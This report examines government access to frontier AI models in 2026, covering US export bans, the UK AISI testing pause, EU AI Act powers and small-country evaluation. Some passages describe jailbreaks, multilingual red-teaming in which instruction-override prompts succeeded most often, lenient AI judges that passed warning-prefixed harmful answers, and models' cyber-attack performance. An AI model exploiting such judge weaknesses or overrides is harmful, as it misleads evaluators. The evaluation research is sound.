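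OpenAI saw an opportunity, and in May George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model with similar hacking abilities. No law required the offer, but OpenAI gave up little by making it, and it made the company's rival look uncooperative.

On 2 June Anthropic also extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, reported that Anthropic offered ENISA the model at about the same time, and that the two began to discuss how the agency could use it securely. Security is a plausible reason for some of the delay, because an intruder who reached the model through a careless tester could use it to attack others. AISI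 probably had less to arrange, because it had tested Anthropic's models before and works closely with British intelligence.

### The June export ban

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is the version for the general public, with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department.

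The order was an export control, a rule governments normally use to keep weapons and sensitive technology from other countries. American law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreigners there, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, evidently because it had no quick way to check.

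In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

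AISI had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before Fable's launch, alongside the US government and private firms. But the order made no exception for allied governments, so a British tester lost access like any other foreigner.

The US government lifted the ban after about three weeks, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, but foreign testers did not automatically regain access to Mythos. Anthropic first restored it to "a set of US organizations", with the government's approval, according to the announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. On 1 July the Commission said the company's offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports.

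By then the US government had also begun to influence OpenAI's releases. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The president's executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary process for labs to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and had ruled out making it a licensing system. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that, according to OpenAI's executives, this process did not exist yet.

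In August, sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, which the sources disputed. After the June order, a company would have had good reason to treat a government request as more than a suggestion.

The White House's review process applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Once released, open-weight models are much harder to keep from foreign testers.

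### ENISA gets two models

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that ENISA had waited much longer for a Mythos model. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. It got a Mythos model five months after Anthropic first announced one, and more than three months after the company agreed in principle to share it.

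The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to the public, while Mythos was never generally available, and the American export ban took up about three weeks of the wait. OpenAI had also been talking to the Commission since May, so it may have settled the practical arrangements before GPT-6 Astra existed.

Even then, ENISA did not have Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1, which had come out on 1 September. Neither the company nor the Commission said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency was using. The configuration affects what ENISA can learn, because safeguards can hide a model's capabilities.

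### Britain loses its early look

While ENISA was getting access, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had left the British institute out, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now and that it was working with the US government to add foreign partners. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a Financial Times report that similar American organisations had received the model.

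METR, an American tester, had access to the model for ten business days before its release and could see its reasoning (METR, 2026). It studied how well the model could do AI research, so it was not a substitute for Britain's AISI, which is best known for its work on hacking.

AISI still had some access to the technology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, so AISI's staff could presumably have used it like any other customer. But they lost the chance to find problems before the release and to see what the model could do with fewer safeguards.

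On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

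The policy cannot have stopped all pre-release testing by AISI. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it, according to a Cabinet Office statement in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. That was within days of the release of Mythos 5.1. Perhaps American officials had finished with GPT-6 Astra in time for AISI to test it too, or perhaps OpenAI received the request later than Anthropic did, though nobody has published the date of the request. Anthropic may also have decided on its own to be cautious after what had happened in June.

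Others can still test a model before release if the US review goes first, provided the review leaves enough time. Suppose a lab gives a model to the US government 30 days before launch and the review takes 25 days. AISI then has five days, a little more than it had with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the review takes all 30 days, AISI has none unless the lab postpones the launch, which would help its competitors. Depending on how long the review takes, the same request can therefore be a minor inconvenience or rule out early testing by AISI altogether.

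On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report before the White House and the companies had responded to requests for comment. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) said that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change.

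Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but in practice it was longer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal. METR's ten business days with the model must have begun by 18 August, so outsiders were testing it at least 54 days before the reversal. OpenAI's interruption was shorter, since AISI had GPT-6 Astra in early September. AISI also did not get a new model on the day of the reversal. It is known to have had an unreleased OpenAI model again on 10 November.

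On 22 September, two days before the Politico report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the Opus 5.5 launch was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

### Did the request cover Google DeepMind?

The September reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Butcher's account of the reversal adds Google DeepMind to the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again, which implies that AISI had lost access to DeepMind's models too. But no report identifies a model that DeepMind withheld during those weeks. The restriction may have covered DeepMind but had no practical effect, if the company had nothing ready to test.

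The American official's reasoning would extend to DeepMind, which the US government treats as an American lab. NIST's press release on DeepMind's testing agreement with the American centre CAISI, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, lists the company among the "leading U.S. AI labs".

Having the lab in London had not guaranteed access in calmer times either. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* reported in August 2025 that Google had released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without giving it to AISI first. DeepMind correctly replied that AISI had tested the model, but left out that the testing happened only after the release. In a statement in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the company insisted that it was keeping its public commitments. There was no sign of American interference,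 and the British government had no power to make DeepMind share the model before release.

Relations had improved by the end of 2025, when DeepMind and AISI announced their research partnership. In January 2026, a parliamentarian mentioned that DeepMind had shared Gemini 3 before release and asked whether four other labs had done the same. Narayan answered that the government gave no running commentary on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parliament therefore has no regular way to find out whether a lab has missed a test.

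### Britain's voluntary agreements

AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AISI has separate arrangements with each lab, and a lab can break its promise to cooperate without breaking the law.

Voluntary access has worked well for much of AISI's history. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI deep access to their systems in 2025 and worked with them to strengthen the systems' safeguards. A company may let testers see more when it trusts them to be useful and isn't worried that they will fine it. Voluntary access can also start before a model is on sale, when regulators often find it hardest to get access.

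However, a voluntary agreement gives a company no legal reason to refuse its own government. When the White House asked Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had no British legal duty it could cite as a reason to refuse. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and the lack of a power to halt their deployment. It also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee a response when the public and company assessments of a model disagree.

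Other members of parliament had called for a law earlier in the autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a single AI regulator with the power to enforce its rules, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), focused on discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI, so a bill based on it might not give AISI a right to access unreleased models. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also proposed a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

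Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. But the government has put international principles first. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. The nearest thing to a new legal duty so far is Narayan's plan, reported by Butcher, to amend a cybersecurity bill so that operators of critical infrastructure face tighter rules on reporting AI-related breaches. This duty is narrower and would fall mainly on the users of AI models.

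A British access law might have changed what happened in September. If the law had barred Anthropic from selling Fable 5.1 in Britain until AISI had tested it with the safeguards loosened, agreeing to the White House's request would have meant giving up the British launch. The company could have used that to argue for an exception. But the law would not have helped in June, when Anthropic faced a binding order from its home government. DeepMind is the only frontier lab whose headquarters are directly under Parliament's authority, though its parent company would still have to obey American orders.

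### What the AI Office can demand

The EU has the powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models through its AI Office.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to supply documents and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole EU. The Office can request access through the provider's ordinary API or by deeper technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers are broader on paper than any AISI can count on.

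A company that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a client alert by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In serious cases the Commission can tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, but Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra were released too late to qualify.

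The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. Formal requests would also take its small enforcement team a lot of time.

The AI Office has no clear right to test a model before its release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. AISI's voluntary agreements are strongest at this stage. A lab could also argue that a model it offers only to a few American organisations is not on the European market. That argument would be weaker for Mythos, because Anthropic sells the same underlying model in Europe under the name Fable. The AI Office could reply that the model is already on the market and that only the safeguards differ. No European court seems to have considered the point.

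### Expertise, market power or permission?

There are three plausible explanations for who got access in 2026. Labs may share models with testers whose expertise they trust, with governments that control a large market and have a law to back their demands, or with whomever their home government allows.

| Episode | Who got access | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | AISI, but no EU body | Trusted expertise |
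| Export ban, June | No foreign nationals | Home permission |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | AISI before release, ENISA about a week after | Trusted expertise, and OpenAI's own choice |
| Mythos 5, September | ENISA, after a five-month wait | Market power, but weakly |
| Mythos 5.1, September | METR and other American organisations, but not AISI | Home permission |
| Reversal, October | AISI again | Home permission |

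Expertise explains well who got to test models in the spring. AISI had a record of useful tests and Anthropic knew its staff, while the AI Office was new and short of people. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra also fits, since AISI had the model before ENISA did. But expertise cannot explain why Anthropic left AISI out in September. AISI had not become less competent since June, when Anthropic publicly cited its work as evidence that Fable was safe.

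The case for market power rests mostly on timing. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the AI Office's powers began, and the Commission had said in advance that it would use them if necessary. But Anthropic had offered access in June, two months before anyone could compel it. It may have been anticipating the August powers, or it may have wanted Europe's help in fixing software flaws. The Commission has not said whether the pressure led to the agreement. ENISA is also separate from the AI Office and cannot fine anyone under the AI Act, so if the threat of a fine helped, it did so indirectly.

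Permission from the developer's home government explains the abrupt changes in access. Every foreigner lost access to Mythos 5 on the day of the export ban, and Anthropic later restored it first to American organisations that the government had approved. In the autumn AISI lost access after a request from Washington and regained it when Washington withdrew the request. Britain regained access by lobbying, without hiring anyone or passing a law. The evidence for September is weaker than for June because it relies on unnamed officials and press reports that the companies did not confirm.

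But permission alone does not give a tester access to a model. No known American rule stopped Anthropic from sharing Mythos Preview with the EU in April, or DeepMind from giving Gemini 2.5 Pro to AISI in 2025; the companies made those choices. A developer's home country can therefore rule out testers, but the company usually chooses among the rest, and it tends to favour those it knows and finds useful. A law like the AI Act can override the company's choice, but it has not yet overridden a home government's decision.

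Hosting DeepMind and employing excellent testers were therefore not enough to secure Britain's early access to models, and the United States did not need excellent testers to take that access away.

### If EU law demands what US law forbids

American and EU law have not yet directly conflicted. The export ban ended about a month before the AI Office could demand access, and the September request concerned the British institute. They would conflict if the AI Office used Article 92 to request access to a new American model and the Commerce Department then forbade its developer to give any foreign national access.

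The developer would probably obey the US government. An executive who wilfully breaches American export-control law can be imprisoned for up to 20 years, whereas the penalty under the AI Act is a fine on the company. The Act does not list a foreign government's ban as an excuse, although the Commission could take the ban into account when setting the fine.

Moving the tests to the United States would not help a team from Brussels, because the June order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". The Act appears to allow the Commission to appoint American experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. But the US government might object to them sending detailed findings to Brussels, and the EU would be relying on outsiders for its most sensitive work. The simplest solution would be an American licence for named European testers, but the developer's home government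 would still have to grant it.

If nobody finds a way round the ban, the Commission can remove the model from the European market. That would keep a hospital in Lyon from relying on a model that no European authority has examined. It would do much less to prevent hacking, because someone outside the EU could still use the model to attack a European power grid, and the EU's own defenders could no longer use it to find the flaws first.

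The threat might still work indirectly. An American company facing the loss of its European customers would have a strong reason to ask its own government for an exception, and officials there would probably be more receptive to the company than to the Commission. Companies would have less reason to lobby for an exception in response to a British access law, because Britain's market is smaller than the EU's.

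The Commission may be reluctant to fine an American lab for obeying an American order. According to The Next Web, it has already agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act to help European competitiveness, while the US government increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade dispute. A large fine could lead to tariffs on European goods that have nothing to do with AI.

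## What can a country find out for itself about an imported model?

A country can learn a lot about an imported model without the developer's help. Anyone with a paid account can measure how well the model handles local languages, laws and medical practice, which foreign testers rarely check. But a paid account won't reveal what the model could do with its safeguards off, or what went wrong during training.

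### What each level of access allows

The table gives one thing that a small institute can establish at each level of access, and one that it cannot.

| Access | Who has it | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public paid interface | Any customer | How often the model on sale gets a drug dose wrong in Kiswahili | Whether a refusal to help with hacking hides an ability |
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with the hardware | What the model does once someone removes its safeguards | How another company's closed model would behave |
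| Early access | Testers the developer invites | Whether a new model has a flaw the developer could still fix before release | Whether the version that goes on sale will behave the same way |
| Developer's internal records | The developer, and regulators who can demand them | Whether the company ran the tests it reported | Whether the records are complete |

Singapore and South Korea have shown how much testers can do through an interface. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two countries' AI safety institutes tested whether AI agents leak private information during ordinary office work. In one task, an agent arranges a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mention a possible lawsuit against the other company, and the agent must leave this out of its emails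 to that company. Each institute built its own test system and ran 12 tasks ten times on each of three models, for a total of 720 runs across the two institutes.

No model got everything right. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the strongest model finished the job correctly and safely in 58 percent of runs on Singapore's system but only 35 percent on South Korea's, although both institutes used the same scoring criteria and AI judge. Almost all of the difference came from how often it finished the job correctly, since it handled the data safely in all 60 runs on Singapore's system and 59 of 60 on South Korea's. The same model also came first on both systems for the six Korean tasks. A small institute could therefore use a test like this to decide which product leaks less, but it shouldn't expect either percentage to hold in a real office.

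Dangerous abilities are harder to test this way, because a model on general sale may refuse to help with an attack. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) compares the Chinese model with American ones tested with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't arrange. An institute that ran the same comparison through public interfaces might record mostly refusals from the American models. It could then rank Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, above models that are much better at hacking.

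A tester's access also lasts only as long as the company allows. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve African evaluation projects, several of which ran on free credits from technology companies. None of the credits renewed automatically, so researchers had to keep applying for more. A government can avoid that problem by paying for its usage, but it must still accept the company's terms, and the company may close the account of a tester who probes the model too aggressively.

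Early access to a model mainly gives evaluators more time. The five African projects that benchmarked models' abilities reported no access before release, so their results came too late to affect the developers' decisions. Access to developers' internal records is even rarer. The EU's AI Office can demand these records, but a small national institute usually sees only what a company chooses to publish.

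### Joint tests and who supplied the tools

Small institutes can share the work. The international network of government testing bodies has published three joint exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that it did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The table covers the later exercises and the test of data leaks that Singapore and South Korea ran afterwards.

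| Test | Led by | Others that ran models | Test software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan | Australia | Moonshot, from Singapore |
| Agents: data leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore | France, South Korea | Moonshot |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | United Kingdom | Australia, EU AI Office | Inspect, from Britain's AISI, with task code from America's CAISI |
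| Agents: office data leaks, June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | None | Singapore's own system, and Inspect for South Korea |

An institute with a few engineers can start testing models with Inspect, AISI's free software, without first building its own. A tester writes the tasks and the scoring rules. Inspect then gives the model the tasks and tools, records every message and tool call, and stops any run that reaches a set limit. It handles different models in a common format, which helped three institutes run the hacking tasks under matching conditions.

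*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the hacking exercise, in which the institutes gave two open-weight models 119 tasks from two public collections. They then changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped. One model did use up its whole budget in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder collection, but it was repeating itself without making progress.

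That result no longer holds for some newer models, which are still improving at 100 million tokens on a longer attack. Shared tools and advice save a small institute a lot of work, but it needs at least a few people who can tell when the advice is out of date.

### What local testers notice

Small institutes have an advantage in testing languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in ten languages, for which institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. The prompts were designed to make two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, misbehave, for example by helping with crimes, exposing private information or ignoring their instructions. On average, human reviewers judged 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Both models tended to do slightly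 worse outside English, and the prompts meant to override their instructions succeeded most often.

The two models were up to 31 percentage points apart in Kiswahili. Vij and colleagues kept the models' individual results anonymous, so a Kenyan hospital choosing between the two could not tell from these results which did better.

The exercise also tested whether an AI model could replace the human reviewers. The AI judge disagreed with them on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. It usually erred by passing answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. AI judges did worse when assessing agents. Seah and colleagues found that one judge disagreed with humans in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient, and both were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India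 is not a member of the network, so no Indian institute checked the Telugu and Hindi results.

A government that relied on an AI judge would probably overestimate how safe a model is in such languages. To correct the judge, it needs fluent speakers, who are easier for most governments to find than machine-learning engineers.

Local testers also catch faults in the tests themselves. Canada's institute handled the Cantonese tests and judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping would have broken no Canadian law. The institute also found that translation software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of its output.

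*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) is a set of safety tests for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, all verified by people. It notes that many other multilingual tests are machine translations of English ones with little checking. This sort of work takes native speakers, lawyers and some programmers, whom a country can find without a frontier lab.

### Testing models that anyone can download

A developer can't refuse testers access to a model whose weights it has already published. Testers can retrain an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and keep testing the same version for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. France used this freedom in the agent exercise, running its own variation of the tests on a model it hosted.

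CAISI has regularly tested Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025 it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

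CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, a week after its release and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

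In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's general score on Artificial Analysis's index was within three points of the leader's, so a ministry worried about its power grid would not have guessed this difference from the score.

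### How far open models trail closed ones

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models between three and eight months behind the best closed ones. In hacking, the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, and AISI measured a smaller one in July. The lowest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), in which the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis's scores to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best public closed models.

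| Estimate | Published | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Overall | About 8 months |
| AISI, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months, counting from GPT-5.2's release |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Overall | About 3 months |

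These figures suggest that a country can, without anyone's consent, examine models roughly as capable as the best closed models were half a year earlier. They don't form a trend, because they cover different models and tests.

A team that tests GLM-5.2 against a copy of its own power grid software is testing a real threat as well as a substitute for a closed model, because criminals can download the same weights. No lab can enforce safeguards after that, as The Next Web noted in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*, AISI warned that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

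The same team would learn little about how an American closed model will behave on a hospital ward. That depends on the model's own training and safeguards, so the hospital's testers need to use the actual product.

### What makes an evaluation credible?

A minister should believe an evaluation if the testers are competent, nobody with a stake in the result controls their work, they had enough access to answer their question, and others can check the findings. Besides influence from the developer, Adan and colleagues count undue influence from whoever supplies the computers, software or access as a threat to independence. They compared their African cases with AEF-1, a December 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires open-ended access to the model, enough computing power and time, and freedom over methods and the presentation of results.

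Kenya's institute meets some of these conditions but has not been shown to meet others. Its staff are clearly competent at designing tests. For the agent exercise they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and only one other institute outside the leaders contributed any. They also wrote the Kiswahili analysis and helped study the records of the hacking tests. No published report describes them running a model, so it is unknown whether they can get an agent to perform at its best.

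The institute had no evident ties to the developers, but it depended on Singapore, which ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, wrote the annotation guides and led the analysis. Kenya's access was weak as a result. Adan and colleagues found no record that it could rerun the tests or keep using the tools after the exercise ended.

Outsiders can't fully check the results either. Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors of a detailed public report, but it identifies the models only by letters, so another team couldn't repeat the test on the same models and a Kenyan bank couldn't use the report to choose a product. The results are also based on only one run for each combination of model and language.

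Poverty doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Canada is far richer and has no documented model runs in these exercises either, though both countries may have chosen that role. Testing can also be cheap. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on high-end processors for a study of speech recognition in two African languages, and it controlled the design, the computing and the publication. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. It could fix most of these weaknesses without anyone's permission if it ran its ten fraud tasks in Inspect on a named open-weight model, repeated each one ten times and published the records.

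### What should a small institute attempt?

Adan and colleagues want governments and international bodies to fund permanent institutes in Africa, with their own computing power and a real say in what counts as harm. Otherwise, they argue, outsiders will decide which risks get tested, and local ones will go unnoticed. Kenya's tasks give this argument some support, because the agent exercise already had 69 fraud tasks from public collections and Kenya's ten still added risks specific to the region.

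The obvious objection is cost. Australia's institute has A$7.5 million a year, while Britain's has the equivalent of A$132 million. IFP estimates that a technical employee in an American agency costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, Australia's budget would pay for about 14 people and nothing else, too few to cover hacking, biology, medicine, fraud and several languages.

In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) argues that Australia's institute should concentrate on national security. She argues that general testing is no longer scarce, since ten governments now do it, but that few countries can test models using secret intelligence about attackers. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and is spending A$9.9 billion over ten years on its signals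 intelligence agency's cyber programme, whose skills resemble those needed for hacking tests. Merchant wants Australia to lead joint Five Eyes tests of rivals' models, so that the United States has a reason to keep supplying Australia with its best AI.

Merchant's plan fits the budget, but it relies heavily on American gratitude. In September, a month after she published it, the White House asked American labs to hold new models back from Britain's institute. Britain, like Australia, is in the Five Eyes, and its institute has more than 17 times the budget of Australia's. Merchant warns that the United States could take over the testing role or that another ally could fill it first. CAISI and AISI already test the leading Chinese models for hacking and publish results that Australia can read for free. Nobody in Washington or London is likely to check whether a model follows Australian prescribing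 rules, and an institute with a narrow security mandate would not check this either.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that countries without frontier labs can influence how anyone builds these models. If a European rule becomes a real burden, he expects AI companies to enlist the American government against it. He thinks such countries should prepare for AI's effects by building defences against misuse and protecting their economies from losing jobs and income to foreign labs. For the ministry, that would mean strengthening the grid against AI-assisted attacks, whichever model the attackers use.

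Leicht wrote his essay for AI safety campaigners, and his argument is weaker against testing than against regulation. A hospital that tests two products and buys the safer one isn't trying to influence an American lab. Preparing for attacks also requires someone to find out which attacks are now possible, though that person need not be local. An engineer protecting a grid in Nairobi can learn from AISI's results that models now complete long network attacks, and spend the money on defences rather than on testing.

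A very small institute would probably do best to test what no foreign body will, such as medical advice in local languages, and to take most of its evidence on hacking from larger institutes abroad. It would then depend on the governments that run them to keep publishing, and in June American officials told CAISI to pause its public reports.

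## How do countries regulate aircraft, medicines and reactors they do not make?

Countries that import airliners, medicines or reactors rarely redo all the safety work. In a practice regulators call reliance, they accept part of a foreign regulator's assessment and check the rest. They can also usually ban the product, a power that most AI testing bodies lack.

| Product | Who assesses it first | What the importing country checks | Where its expertise comes from |
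|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The authority in the country of design | New features, and points where its own rules differ | Certifying its own industry's aircraft, or help from an authority that does |
| Medicines | A well-resourced foreign regulator or the World Health Organization (WHO) | Local makers and distributors, and side effects after sale | Local pharmacists, doctors and inspectors, plus foreign reports |
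| Reactors (United Arab Emirates) | The regulator in the country of design | Parts that are new, especially risky or affected by local conditions | Foreign staff and contractors, and later its own trained citizens |

### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The aviation authority of the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it first. For Boeing that is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Other authorities then validate the certificate, checking selected parts of the design before accepting it. In June 2012 Boeing asked both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to approve the 737 MAX, and both did in March 2017. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that an agreement between the EU and the United States governed how much the European engineers were involved. They concentrated on the main features presented to them as new, such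 as the engines and cockpit displays, and on differences between European and American rules.

This method fails if nobody points out the dangerous part. The MAX had new software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. EASA found that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to its engineers as either new or critical. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing all 157 on board.

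The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed both Boeing and regulatory capture at the FAA, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it oversaw. The FAA let some Boeing employees check Boeing's designs on its behalf. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation but did not tell the FAA. In other cases FAA managers overruled their own safety experts at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 43 percent of FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

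The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is not a neutral source, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. EASA also found serious weaknesses in how Boeing had assessed the plane's safety.

After the first crash, EASA adopted the FAA's emergency instructions for pilots on the day the FAA issued them. After the second, China grounded the MAX on 11 March, EASA on 12 March, and Canada and the United States on 13 March. The FAA had the closest access to Boeing, yet it acted later than several authorities with less. Grounding a plane takes much less expertise than certifying one. Two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed in similar ways within five months, and an authority could act on that before anyone knew exactly what was wrong.

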